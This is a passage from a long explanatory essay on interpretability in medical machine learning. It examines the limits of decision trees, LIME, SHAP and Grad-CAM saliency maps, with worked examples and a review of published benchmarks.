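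The published leaves also let a reader check the tree against its own rule. One leaf, group E, has a heart attack rate of 8%, which is above the cut-off, but it is missing from Skyscape's list of groups to admit. Anyone can find this mismatch by comparing 14 percentages with the cut-off, and can then ask a cardiologist whether patients in group E should be admitted. A researcher would have to run many test cases to find a similar inconsistency in a black box.

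### Size and depth

A doctor can work through the chest-pain tree in a few minutes, so it passes the strict test of interpretability, which is whether a person can carry out the whole computation in reasonable time. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that a tree can pass or fail depending on whether we consider the size of the whole model or the work needed for one prediction. A tree ten questions deep can contain 1,023 questions. A doctor with one patient has to answer only ten of them, but a hospital committee that wants to check the tree before anyone uses it has to read them all. If one branch contains a dangerous rule, such as the one that assigned a lower risk to pneumonia patients with asthma, people may not notice it until a patient reaches that branch.

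Deep trees also have too few patients in each leaf. If Goldman and colleagues had built a tree with 1,024 leaves from their 1,379 patients, the average leaf would have held fewer than two people, so its percentage would have meant very little.

Some medical relationships take many questions to represent in a decision tree. *Demystifying the Black Box* (Moss, Corsar and colleagues, 2022), a review of predictive models for intensive care patients with brain injuries, lists an inability to represent linear relationships among the drawbacks of trees. If the risk of death rises steadily with age, a tree can only approximate the rise in steps, and each step takes another question. A regression formula or a scoring system needs only one term for age and may be easier to follow than a tree.

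### Tree ensembles

A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. In a random forest, the program builds each tree from a random sample of the patients and considers only a random selection of features for each question. The forest's prediction is the majority vote or the average of its trees. In a boosted ensemble, the program builds the trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs.

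Random forests and boosted ensembles consist entirely of trees, but people usually cannot follow them. Suppose a random forest has 500 trees and each prediction requires answering ten questions per tree. A doctor who spent five seconds on each of the 5,000 questions would need almost seven hours, compared with less than a minute for a single tree of the same depth. Reading one of the 500 trees would not help much, since it contributes only one vote. A later tree in a boosted ensemble makes little sense on its own, because it only adjusts the sum of the earlier ones. Rudin therefore classes both models, like deep networks, as complex classifiers.

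A few ensembles are small enough to follow. The model that supplied the guesses in the comparison with GOSDT's commercial competitor was a boosted ensemble of 40 trees with one question each. Each tree adds one of two fixed amounts, depending on the answer, so the model works like a scoring system with 40 items. Someone with a calculator and enough time could work through it. Whether people can follow a model therefore depends on how much computation it requires, and the word "tree" in a product description doesn't establish that they can.

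### Small changes in the data

A greedy tree can change completely when its training data change slightly. Suppose that in the cyst example, a question about a blood marker came a close second to the duct question. The blood marker question puts 34 of the sick patients in a group of 48 and the other six in a group of 52, for an average impurity of 0.304, against 0.300 for the duct question. Then a radiologist remeasures one sick patient's duct and gets 4.9 mm instead of 5.1 mm. This moves the patient to the narrow-duct group and raises the duct question's impurity to 0.314, so the program now starts with the blood marker. Because the blood marker splits the patients into different groups, the program may also choose different questions further down.

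The two trees would be about equally accurate: with the new measurement, using the duct question alone gives 21 errors, and using the blood marker alone gives 20. There can be many trees with nearly equal accuracy, which together form the Rashomon set. But a doctor who read one tree would think that the diagnosis depended on the duct, and a doctor who read the other would think that it depended on the blood marker. Each tree correctly shows what it computes, but leaving a feature out doesn't show that the feature is unimportant.

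Experiments by Angelino and colleagues suggest that keeping models small reduces this problem. They ran CORELS ten times on the Florida data, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time. With λ = 0.005, the ten rule lists were nearly the same apart from the order of the rules. When they allowed only age and earlier offences as features, all ten lists were identical. Lower values of λ produced longer, less consistent lists. This is a fairly mild test, because any two training sets shared eight-ninths of their records, and each contained more than 6,000 people. A medical tree based on a few hundred patients is probably less stable.

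A doctor can follow the tree in use today despite its instability. Instability becomes a practical problem if the hospital rebuilds the tree every year with data from new patients, because doctors who have learned one set of questions may then face a different set.

### Questions that make no difference

For the patient with a 7 mm duct and no solid lump, the tree's path is "wide duct, no lump, therefore healthy". The absence of a lump was enough for this diagnosis. The wide duct did not contribute, because the tree would also have called her healthy if her duct had been narrow. A doctor who reads the whole path as the reason might conclude that a wide duct is reassuring, when in the data it is a warning sign.

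Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, study this problem in general. They define an explanation of a verdict as a set of answers that guarantees the verdict whatever the other answers are, and that no longer does so if any answer is removed. A question on the path is redundant if such an explanation omits it. One of their examples is an optimal sparse tree, built by a predecessor of GOSDT, that classifies positions in noughts and crosses. One path has five questions, each about whether a particular square contains an X, but an X in both the bottom-right and the top-right square is enough to guarantee the verdict. They confirm this by checking all eight combinations of answers to the other three questions.

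They also prove that redundancy is sometimes unavoidable. For some classification problems, even the smallest tree has paths far longer than the explanation requires, and there is no limit to how large the gap can become. They conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. They warn that in medicine, unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

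This conclusion weakens premise 2 less than it may seem to. The path is still an accurate record of the computation, since the program did check the duct before it checked for a lump. The duct question is also redundant only if the doctor looks at the verdict alone. It matters if the doctor uses the share of sick patients in the leaf, as the treatment threshold requires, because the risk is 40% in the patient's leaf and 10% in the leaf for narrow ducts. When every leaf has a different risk, no question on a path is redundant, because a different answer could always lead to a different risk.

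Doctors who do rely on a tree's verdicts can use methods from Izza and colleagues that remove the redundant questions from a path in negligible time. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) had already presented a fast test for whether a path contains any. The shortened path is a post-hoc explanation, but it can be proved faithful because the method can examine every path in the tree. A hospital that chooses a tree may therefore still want an explanation method.

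### Features that are black boxes themselves

A person can follow a question in a decision tree only if they understand the feature it tests. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* separately requires that each input to the model be understandable on its own. A doctor can answer questions in the chest-pain tree by looking at the electrocardiogram or pressing on the patient's chest. A tree for raw CT scans might instead test whether the 4,017th pixel is brighter than some value. Anyone could check this, but a radiologist would learn nothing about the pancreas from it.

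The feature can also be the output of a black box. Moss and colleagues describe the Bispectral Index, a score for the depth of anaesthesia that a commercial monitor computes from brain recordings. The manufacturer has published the principles behind the score but not the exact formula. A doctor could easily follow a tree that tests whether this score is below 40, but not how the monitor arrived at a score of 38. Similarly, a hospital could build a two-question tree from PANDA's output and the patient's age. The tree would be small, but nearly all of the computation would take place inside PANDA's network, where nobody could follow it.

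Trees are limited in what they can do with images, because a radiologist or a neural network must first describe the scan in meaningful terms, such as the width of a duct. If a network does this, the tree shows how the program combined the measurements, but doctors still have to check the measurements for accuracy. They can check a duct's width by measuring it with an on-screen ruler.

### Understanding the model and understanding the disease

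Even when a tree passes all of these tests, following it shows only how the tree reaches a diagnosis. Rudin distinguishes between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works, and an example from Moss and colleagues shows the difference. APACHE II is a score for the severity of illness in intensive care that adds up points for 12 physiological measurements taken on admission. Anyone who can add can reproduce the score without medical training, but explaining why a high score means that a patient is severely ill requires knowing what the measurements indicate about the body.

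A tree learns associations, which can mislead even when every question in the tree is clear. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a formula that predicts flu from vaccination and other features. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the formula also includes old age or a weak immune system. Trees have the same problem, because the meaning of an answer depends on which other questions are on the path. Angelino and colleagues caution that their rule lists are predictive rather than causal models, so the lists don't show what would happen if someone intervened.

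The question about the lump in the cyst example could hide an error of this kind. Suppose doctors at the training hospital used an additional ultrasound examination to look for solid lumps, but only in patients they already suspected of having cancer. In the records, "no lump" would then mean either that a doctor found none or that nobody looked. At another hospital that examines every patient, "no lump" would always mean that a doctor found none, and the leaf's risk of 40% could be badly wrong there. A surgeon could follow the path correctly and find both questions medically sensible, but could not discover the problem without knowing how the training hospital kept its records, which the tree does not show.

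## LIME and the limits of explaining one prediction with a simpler model

A hospital that uses a random forest or a neural network instead of a small tree can still give doctors a reason for each prediction, but a separate program has to produce it. Premise 3 is that such post-hoc explanations do not reliably show what the black box computed. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one of the most popular of these programs for tabular data. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it to explain single predictions of any classifier. LIME only needs to run the black box, so it also works on a secret model if the owner lets people submit test cases.

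In the LIME paper's example, a model diagnoses a patient with flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with their own knowledge of flu and decide whether to trust the diagnosis.

### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME deals with one patient at a time, in five steps:

1. It creates many artificial patients by randomly changing some of the real patient's features.
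2. It runs the black box on each artificial patient and records the output.
3. It gives each artificial patient a closeness score, which is higher the more the artificial patient resembles the real one.
4. It fits a simple formula to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and counts the closest artificial patients most.
5. It reports the weights in this formula as the explanation.

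Let f be the black box, x the real patient and z an artificial one. LIME also describes z by a list z′ of ones and zeros, where a one means that z matches x on that feature. It then looks for the simple model g with the lowest value of

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The sum measures how far g's outputs are from those of the black box, with each squared difference multiplied by the closeness score π. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues let the user choose a maximum number of features and rule out any longer formula. The closeness score is

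$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where D is the distance between the two patients and σ is the kernel width, which the user can also set. With a small width, only artificial patients very similar to the real one affect the formula. With a very large width, all of them count about equally.

LIME is fast for models like random forests. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. By the earlier estimate, a doctor would need almost seven hours to work through a forest of 500 trees.

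Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out mathematically how the standard LIME software handles tables. The software divides each measurement into four ranges, each containing a quarter of the training patients. To create an artificial patient, it picks a range at random for each measurement, then a value within that range. An artificial patient matches the real one on a measurement if both values are in the same range.

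The LIME software samples each measurement separately and ignores correlations between them. Direct bilirubin, for example, is part of total bilirubin, but LIME can create a patient whose direct bilirubin is higher than the total. The black box was not trained on such patients, so its output for them may be arbitrary, but LIME still uses that output to build the explanation.

The explanation also depends on the real patient only through the ranges that the patient's values fall into. Suppose a black box classifies every cyst above 4 cm as malignant, and the top quarter of training patients had cysts above 3 cm. Two otherwise identical patients with cysts of 3.2 cm and 5 cm then get the same weights, apart from random variation, although the black box gives them opposite diagnoses.

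LIME works well for some black boxes. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that if the black box is a weighted sum, LIME's weights are proportional to the true ones, and features the black box does not use get a weight of zero, apart from random variation. But for models that divide patients into groups by cut-offs, as trees do, they found artefacts that can mislead the reader.

### Two different models with the same explanation

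Suppose that model M1 says "malignant" only if a patient has both sign A and sign B, and that model M2 says so if the patient has either. LIME has to explain the verdict for a patient with both signs. There are four possible samples, and the outputs are 1 for malignant and 0 for benign:

| Sample | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

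If all four samples count equally, the weight of A is the average output with A minus the average output without it. For M1 this is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and for M2 it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The same is true of B, so LIME gives both signs a weight of 0.5 in both models. The two formulas have different constant terms, but LIME's explanation normally includes only the feature weights.

If the closeness score instead halves with each sign removed, the four samples count 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. For M1, the average output with A rises to 1/1.5 = 0.67, and without A it stays at 0. For M2, the average is 1 with A and 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 without it. The weights are now 0.67 for M1 and 0.33 for M2. LIME now distinguishes the models only because the user chose a different setting.

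The default setting does not solve the problem. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* gives the default kernel width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns in the data, so adding irrelevant columns makes the closeness scores more equal. The last two rows of the next table use this width for data with 20 columns. In the final row, "sign A" means a measurement is in its top quarter, so the software's sampling rule gives it to only a quarter of the artificial patients.

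| Setting | Weight of each sign, M1 | Weight of each sign, M2 |
|---|---|---|
| All samples count equally | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Closeness halves with each sign removed | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Default width, half of the samples have each sign | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Default width, a quarter of the samples have each sign | 0.26 | 0.74 |

A doctor who learned from the second row that high weights mean "both signs are necessary" would draw the wrong conclusion from the fourth.

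The difference matters if a radiologist looks at the scan again and decides that sign B was an artefact. M1's output would then change to "benign", and the surgeon might cancel the operation, while M2's output would still be "malignant". A tree with two questions makes this difference visible, because M1's tree still checks for B when a patient has sign A, while M2's tree goes straight from A to "malignant" and checks for B only in patients without A.

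Molnar writes that there is no good way to find the best kernel width and that changing it can sometimes reverse an explanation. He advises trying several widths and seeing whether the explanations make sense. This is risky for a medical classifier, because a developer who keeps the width with the most sensible explanation may hide the errors that the explanation should reveal. *LIME* also warns that people can deliberately manipulate such explanations to hide a model's biases. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier theoretical study of LIME, advises users not to read much into the size of the weights.

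### Repeated runs

LIME uses random samples, so two runs on the same patient and model can give different explanations. More samples reduce this random error. For M1 with equal closeness scores, the estimate of the 0.5 weight is typically off by about 0.05 with 100 samples and by less than 0.01 with 5,000.

Even small errors matter when features have similar weights. If two features have true weights of 0.30 and 0.29, and the random error in each is about 0.02, their order will be wrong in more than a third of runs. If the software lists only the top few features, one doctor may see the first feature and another the second for the same prediction about the same patient. *S-LIME* (2021) shows such instability in practice by repeatedly explaining one prediction of a random forest with 500 trees. It attributes part of the problem to the method that selects the few features for the formula, which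 can let in irrelevant ones.

Researchers measure instability in several ways. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes two indices, one for whether repeated runs select the same features and one for whether those features get the same weights. *BayLIME* (2020) uses Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement between runs on the ranking of features to 1 for complete agreement. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on images of documents, averages the rank correlation between all pairs of runs. Instability depends on the model, the number of features and the number of samples, so a score from one study is a poor guide to the instability of another classifier's explanations.

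The simplest remedy is to use more samples. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the weights approach fixed values as the number of samples grows. But each sample requires another run of the black box, and Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. *S-LIME* therefore proposes a statistical method for calculating how many samples each explanation needs.

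Other remedies have drawbacks. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) mentions fixing the random seed, the number that determines which samples the program draws. Every run then gives the same explanation, but only because it repeats the same random errors. *OptiLIME* (2020), a paper on diagnostic programs, discusses a method that uses real training patients instead of random samples. This method is stable but may describe the black box badly where there are few training patients, as with a rare tumour.

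*BayLIME* uses Bayesian regression, which combines the samples with prior assumptions about the weights. This kind of regression can also give a range for each weight, so a doctor could see that 0.30 and 0.29 are too close to rank. But the range covers only random error. With unlimited samples and equal closeness scores, the range would shrink to the single value 0.5 for both M1 and M2, and the doctor still could not tell whether the patient needed both signs for the diagnosis.

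### SHAP and disagreement between methods

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between a model's output for a patient and a baseline output among the patient's features. Each feature's share is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added.

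Lundberg and Lee prove that only this division meets three conditions they consider desirable. One is that the shares and the baseline add up to the model's actual output. LIME can violate this condition. For M1 with equal closeness scores, its formula gives the patient 0.75 instead of 1.

However, SHAP also depends on a choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof does not specify how to value a feature that the method has not yet added. If SHAP treats such a feature as an absent sign, it gives A and B 0.5 each for both M1 and M2, as LIME did. If SHAP treats it as unknown, and half of all patients have each sign independently of the other, it gives them 0.375 each for M1 and 0.125 each for M2.

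With so many choices, different methods often give different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study in which practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the same prediction. One pair was a LIME and a SHAP explanation for a defendant in the COMPAS data. Across all pairs, practitioners judged that the two explanations completely agreed in 4% of responses, mostly agreed in 28%, mostly disagreed in 50% and completely disagreed in 18%. These are people's judgements of the pairs in the study, so they don't show how often LIME and SHAP would disagree about patients.

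When LIME and SHAP disagree, a surgeon has two different explanations of the same model and no obvious way of deciding which to use. The duct tree and the blood-marker tree in the earlier example also pointed to different features, but they were separate models.

### How faithful the explanations are on average

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained regression formulas and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, and limited the models to ten words per prediction. LIME found more than 90% of the words that the models had actually used. A rival method that removed one word at a time did poorly on the trees, because removing a single word often made no difference. (M2 has the same property: it still says "malignant" if the patient loses either sign.)

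This is good evidence that LIME can find the right features, at least in small models, but it does not show that LIME describes how a model combines them. In the A-and-B example, LIME would score 100% on this test for both models while giving them the same explanation.

*Beyond Post hoc Explanations* (Singh, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025), a medical imaging meta-analysis of 67 studies, reports a much worse figure, saying that LIME and SHAP achieve only 30–40% fidelity to what the models do. This would strongly support premise 3, but the paper's own table puts only SHAP in that range, with an average fidelity score of 0.38. LIME averages 0.81, and Grad-CAM, a method that produces saliency maps, averages 0.54.

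The scores are also correlations, not percentages of cases. They are calculated by masking the parts of an image that an explanation marks as important, recording how much the model's output changes, and correlating importance with change. A correlation of 0.38 could mean that nearly all explanations were mediocre, or that some were excellent and others useless. Singh and colleagues conclude that explanations misrepresent the model's reasoning in 55–68% of cases, but they do not show how they got from correlations to cases. Subtracting the three scores from 1 gives 19%, 62% and 46%.

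The results of the meta-analysis also varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any one classifier. Its reference list has only 38 entries, too few to identify all 67 studies. All the studies used images, but premise 3 also needs testing on tables. The meta-analysis and its score of 0.81 are therefore weak evidence about whether LIME is usually right or wrong.

### Whether an incomplete explanation must be wrong

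Rudin argues that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, and her argument does not depend on such measurements. Ribeiro and colleagues partly agree, writing that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. But they think an explanation only has to match the model's behaviour near the patient in question.

An explanation can leave out part of a model and still be true. The counterfactual "M1 would have predicted benign without sign B" is exactly true, and the path a doctor follows through a tree is accurate even though it omits every other branch. A LIME explanation is true only if the black box behaves roughly like a weighted sum around this patient, and M1 does not. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation of this form may not exist if the model is highly nonlinear even near the patient. They suggest measuring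 how well the formula fits the samples and showing the result to the user.

Rudin proposes calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Both terms suit LIME well. In the four equally weighted samples, M1's output is on average 0.5 higher when sign A is present. A doctor would be misled only by taking this number as a description of how M1 produced its prediction.

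Rudin's claim that nobody can trust an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is weaker, because the hospital can run both models on every patient. Among the 670 flagged patients in the earlier example, the two would disagree on about 67, and the doctor could identify those cases and ignore their explanations. For the other 603, the doctor would not know whether both models made the same prediction for the same reasons. Her example of race and rearrest, in which a second model reproduces the first one's predictions from a different feature, therefore shows a more serious problem than the 10% disagreement.

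For a surgeon about to remove a pancreas, a faithful local explanation would be enough if it showed whether the recommendation depends on any doubtful or medically irrelevant finding. For doubtful findings, the hospital can get an exact answer without LIME by changing them and running the black box again. Three doubtful yes-or-no findings have eight possible combinations, so eight runs show exactly when the recommendation would change, however complicated the model is. Premise 3 is right about the weights that LIME reports, but it is too broad because some post-hoc explanations are exactly true of the model.

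Rerunning the model with a feature changed works only if someone suspects the right feature, and often nobody would think to suspect an irrelevant one. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the correct answer. A tree that used this number would show it in one of its questions. A doctor using a black box would be unlikely to think of changing it, but LIME varies all the features and would probably list it.

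Their own experiments include a real example of such a discovery. A classifier trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was right on 94% of test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. On a new collection of websites, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained without many of these words was right on 69.0% of the websites, although it had scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%. Testing on the websites also revealed the problem, but LIME helped identify its cause.

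A hospital could combine the two methods by using LIME to find suspicious features and then rerunning the black box with each one changed separately. If the prediction changes, the model certainly uses that feature. But if LIME finds no suspicious features, the model may still use some. In the earlier example of a disease that occurs when exactly one of two blood markers is raised, LIME with equally weighted samples would give both markers a weight of zero, even though a correct model would use only those markers.

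Medical researchers have drawn different conclusions from these weaknesses. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) heterogeneous survivors bias-corrected treatment effects* (Xia, Chang and colleagues, 2023) uses an interpretable model to study hospital readmissions from insurance claims, citing evidence that post-hoc methods disagree with each other and fail to recover a model's known workings. *A critical moment in machine learning in medicine* (Ciobanu-Caraus, Aicher and colleagues, 2024) recommends simple models wherever possible but accepts methods such as LIME and SHAP where a complex model is necessary. Its main example is medical imaging. A doctor cannot simply rerun an imaging model without sign B, because the model's inputs are pixels, not signs.

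## Grad-CAM and the limits of showing where a network looks

The usual post-hoc explanation for an image classifier is a saliency map. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used methods in medical imaging. The method produces a heat map with the warmest colours over the regions that count most towards a chosen diagnosis.

A surgeon who sees a bright patch over the pancreas might conclude that there is a lesion there, that the network relied on that area, or that it recognised signs of cancer in it. Each conclusion needs different evidence. Premise 3 is about what the network computed, so a map that marks the lesion perfectly can still be a bad explanation of the network's output.

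### How Grad-CAM builds a map

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter responds to a particular pattern and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the pattern is present. Later layers combine the feature maps of earlier ones. The maps in the last convolutional layer respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and still show roughly where they are in the image. The network then turns these maps into a score for each class.

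Grad-CAM works backwards from the score for one class, such as "malignant":

1. For every cell of every final feature map, it calculates the gradient, meaning how fast the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
2. It averages the gradients over each feature map to get that map's weight.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds up the results.
4. It sets negative numbers to zero and stretches the grid over the original image.

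If $A^k$ is the k-th feature map, Z the number of cells in it and $y^c$ the score for class c, the weight of the map is

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

and the heat map is

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Take a tiny network with two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. Map 1 responds to an irregular edge, which it finds in the top left, and has a weight of 2 for "malignant". Map 2 responds to the smooth wall of a harmless cyst, which it finds in the bottom right, and has a weight of −1. Then

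$$2\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-1\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\mathrm{ReLU}}\;\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The heat map shows only the top left cell and omits the evidence against cancer. Suppose this network's score is the sum of the four cells' values before the last step, and a positive score means "malignant". The patient's score is 2 − 1 = 1. If the signal from the smooth wall were three times as strong, the score would be 2 − 3 = −1 and the network would classify the case as "benign", but the heat map for "malignant" would be the same.

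Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative numbers to show only what supports the chosen class. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted other objects too and were worse at locating the right one. They also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients. In the example, the weights become −2 and 1, and the heat map shows only the bottom right. A hospital that displayed both maps would also show the surgeon the evidence against cancer.

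Averaging the gradients can cause a different error. Suppose the gradients in map 1 are −1 in the top left and 3 in the other three cells. The average is still 2, so Grad-CAM marks the top left as evidence for cancer, although a stronger signal there would lower the score. This cannot happen in networks that average each final feature map and add up the averages with fixed weights, because the gradients within each map are equal. For such networks, the grid before Grad-CAM's last step divides the score exactly among the regions, apart from any constant term, but the picture the doctor sees leaves out the negative values.

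### How coarse the map is

Many networks reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to final feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. (The two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used have 14 by 14 cells.) If a chest X-ray shows an area 35 cm wide, each cell in a 7-by-7 grid is 5 cm across, and a round nodule 1 cm in diameter fills about 3% of a cell. The software usually smooths the transitions between cells, which makes the heat map look more detailed than the 49 values used to draw it.

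A bright cell also doesn't prove that the network used the pixels directly beneath it. Each value in the last layer depends on an area of the image much larger than its own cell, because every earlier layer mixes in information from neighbouring positions.

Selvaraju and colleagues offer a sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the heat map by the output of guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is an older method that traces the score back to individual pixels and discards negative gradients at each layer. The names Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM are easy to confuse, but the two methods have performed very differently in some tests.

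### Whether the map matches the lesion

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two sets of chest X-rays. One set had 10,675 images, some showing a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the other had 14,863 images, some showing pneumonia. Radiologists had marked where the disease was. Arun and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 1, with higher scores for maps that covered the disease without marking healthy pixels.

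They compared the methods with networks trained specifically to locate the disease, and with a much simpler baseline, the average of all the markings in the training and validation data, which puts the same marks on every patient.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average marks on every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
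| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which builds its map out of whole regions, performed best on both datasets. Grad-CAM did about as well as the average of the marks for pneumothorax and worse than the average for pneumonia. That average shows where the disease usually appears, so a doctor looking for either disease would have learned at least as much from it as from Grad-CAM.

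Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists marked ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images to show how far experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but it was on average 26.6% worse than the second group of radiologists, measured by the area where two markings overlap divided by the total area they cover. It was 29.4% worse on a more lenient measure, which counted only whether the brightest point lay inside the marked region.

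The averages combine very different results. Grad-CAM overlapped better than the radiologists for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, but 76.2% worse for lung lesions. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. This is a problem for surgical decisions because a suspected cancer is often a small lesion. The comparison also covered only true positives, so it didn't assess the maps for false positives, the cases that could lead to an unnecessary operation.

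Newer tests on other kinds of scan have given mixed results. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, trained six networks on 7,216 brain MRI images and compared the maps from several methods, including Grad-CAM and LIME, with experts' outlines of the tumours. The maps located the tumours poorly, although the networks classified about 95% of the test images correctly. But *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images, with the brightest point inside the lesion 91% of the time. The few lesions the maps missed were typically smaller than 3 mm or had low contrast. A hospital therefore can't assume that a result for one network and kind of scan will hold for another.

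A map can match the lesion poorly and still be a good explanation, because the network may have used something other than the lesion. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A network could learn that a tube means pneumothorax, and a faithful map would then mark the tube and get a low score. Saporta and colleagues also caution that it is hard to tell whether a poor match comes from the network or the saliency method.

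### Whether the map reflects what the network uses

Researchers can test the explanation itself by changing the network and seeing whether the map changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of a network that recognises objects in photographs with random ones. They worked down through the layers from the output in 17 steps, until nothing the network had learned was left. A map that explains what the network has learned should look very different by then.

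In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained smaller networks to memorise them. These networks matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a method gives much the same map for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map cannot explain how the image relates to its correct label.

Grad-CAM passed these tests, as did plain gradients, which show how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In the first test, their maps hardly changed as the network lost everything it had learned. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradients between a blank image and the real one, had mixed results. The numbers in its maps changed, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph.

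Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without a trained model, produces pictures very similar to some of these maps. A radiologist might find a sharply outlined tumour in a Guided Grad-CAM map convincing, even if the outline came mostly from the scan and very little from the network's reasoning.

Later studies complicated these results. Arun and colleagues repeated the first test on chest X-rays with a different criterion for passing. A method passed if its maps for the trained and random networks were less similar than its maps for two randomly chosen patients.

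| Method | Adebayo and colleagues, photographs and simple images | Arun and colleagues, pneumothorax | Arun and colleagues, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Plain gradients | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| XRAI | Not tested | Fail | Fail |

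*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test result also depends on the images. When the images contained two objects, only one of which determined the correct label, guided backpropagation passed as well. When a photograph contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it because there is nothing else in the picture. Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared.

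Grad-CAM is the only method in the table that passed every test, though its first pass was not clear-cut. On structural similarity, one of the measures Adebayo and colleagues used, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends in some way on the network's weights. The map could change whenever the network changes and still be wrong every time. The maps in Asare's study also passed a test of this kind, while XRAI, the method that was best at finding the disease in the study by Arun and colleagues, failed it. XRAI may mark a suspicious region largely because the region stands out in the X-ray, which is useful for finding disease but not for checking a network.

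Covering parts of the image is a more direct test. If the score falls sharply when a patch is hidden, the network was using that patch. Selvaraju and colleagues did this for 2,510 photographs and compared the changes in score with the brightness of the map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, where 1 is a perfect match in order and 0 is no relationship. Both did better than the rival methods, which scored between 0.168 and 0.220, but both correlations are weak. The meta-analysis by Singh and colleagues gives Grad-CAM a higher average on medical images, but its evidence is too weak to be conclusive.

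Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice from different random starting points and compared the Grad-CAM maps. The maps' similarity was below the midpoint of the scale for pneumothorax and above it for pneumonia. Differences between the maps could confuse doctors whenever a hospital retrains its network, but they are not evidence that the maps are unfaithful, because two networks with equal accuracy may use different parts of an X-ray.

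### Whether the map shows how a region was used

Even a perfectly faithful map of locations would leave out what the network found there. Rudin illustrates this with a photograph of a Siberian husky. One saliency map shows the evidence for a husky, and another shows the evidence for a flute. Both highlight the dog's face and look almost the same. Someone who saw only the first map would probably think the network had recognised the eyes and muzzle, but the second map would have looked just as convincing as an explanation for "flute".

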